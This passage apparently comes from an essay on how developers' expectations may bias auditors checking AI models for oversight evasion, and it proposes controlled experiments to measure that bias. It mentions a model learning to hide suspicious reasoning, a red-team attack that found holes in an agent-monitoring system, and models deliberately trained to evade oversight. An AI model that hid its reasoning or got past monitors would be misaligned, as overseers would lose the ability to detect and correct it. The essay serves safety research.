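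Seeing a developer's claims also lets auditors challenge those that might be wrong. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

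An AI auditor also has no exemplar, so she compares a transcript with a description, such as "subverts its developers' intentions". The developer's hypothesis can mislead her as an exemplar can, by suggesting what to look for. But without an agreed definition, two auditors may disagree because they mean different things by "subvert", and shielding them from the hypothesis won't resolve that disagreement.

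The lack of an exemplar also makes control models harder to use. A laboratory can take a filler print from someone known to have been elsewhere, but nobody can certify that a large AI model lacks a subtle trait. An earlier version of the model is a control only for traits that later training added, and an auditor may recognize it from its writing style or weaker abilities.

Some audits hardly need shielding. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. If an attack gets past the monitor, anyone can confirm it by repeating the attack, whatever the attackers expected. Hiding the system's design from them would only have slowed them down. Expectations are a greater danger when auditors decide to stop searching, because whether they miss a vulnerability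 depends heavily on how hard they tried to find one.

### An experiment with identical transcripts

Researchers could measure the size of the bias by showing auditors identical transcripts and randomly varying what the auditors hear about the developer's expectations. They would tell one group that extensive testing had found no sign that the model evades oversight, tell another that the developer suspects it does, and tell a third nothing about the developer's view. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether reassurance makes auditors too lenient or suspicion makes them too harsh.

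Half the transcripts should come from models trained to have a tendency to evade oversight, and half from the same models before that training. The researchers would then know which model produced each transcript. But a model with the tendency will not act on it every time, so a panel would still need to agree in advance on which transcripts contain an attempt. The researchers should also include many ambiguous cases.

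Researchers should ask auditors whether each transcript contains an attempt to evade oversight under a written definition, because the developer's opinion does not change what the transcript contains. If they ask whether the model is dangerous, an auditor can sensibly take the developer's suspicion into account, much as participants in the facial recognition experiment could sensibly reject a man who was in prison at the time.

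Auditors would mark the lines that support each verdict. If those who expect evasion mark more lines as suspicious, the expectation has probably changed what they notice. If they mark the same lines but judge more transcripts to be evasive, they are probably accepting weaker evidence for that verdict. Researchers should also report results separately for transcripts with and without an evasion attempt. Suspicion might help auditors catch real evasion as well as produce false accusations, and a developer would want to know how many false accusations come with each additional catch.

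The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose auditors flag 30 percent of transcripts when they expect a safe model and 40 percent when they expect evasion. Researchers would need about 350 independent verdicts under each expectation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But verdicts from the same auditor are not independent, because some people are stricter than others. If each auditor judged 20 transcripts under a single expectation, and differences in strictness accounted for a tenth of the variation in verdicts, researchers would need about 50 auditors for each expectation.

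There may not be enough experienced AI auditors for that. A design that needs fewer would have every auditor judge ten transcripts from "model A", which the developer supposedly trusts, and ten from "model B", which it supposedly suspects. The researchers would swap the transcripts between the labels for half of the auditors. Each auditor's strictness would then affect the judgments of both models equally, and about 35 auditors might be enough if the expectation influenced them all about equally. However, auditors who saw both labels could more easily guess the purpose of the study. An evaluation organization could reduce that risk by mixing the transcripts into ordinary work, if its staff had agreed in advance to occasional covert tests.

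In a second stage, the auditors would question the models themselves. Readers who knew neither what the auditors had been told to expect nor how the model had been trained would then judge the transcripts. If auditors who expected evasion got more of it from the same model, they would have influenced the evidence, as Nim's trainers did, and reading the transcripts carefully afterward could not correct for it.

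Researchers could run a version with AI investigators much sooner, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their investigator. The researchers would give some copies of the investigator a correct hint about the planted behaviour, some a wrong hint and some no hint, and would allow every copy to answer "nothing found". They would also test the investigator on the original model, which was not trained to have the behaviour. The rate of wrong accusations after a wrong hint would measure how easily a developer's mistaken theory misleads an AI auditor, but not how a human auditor would respond to it.
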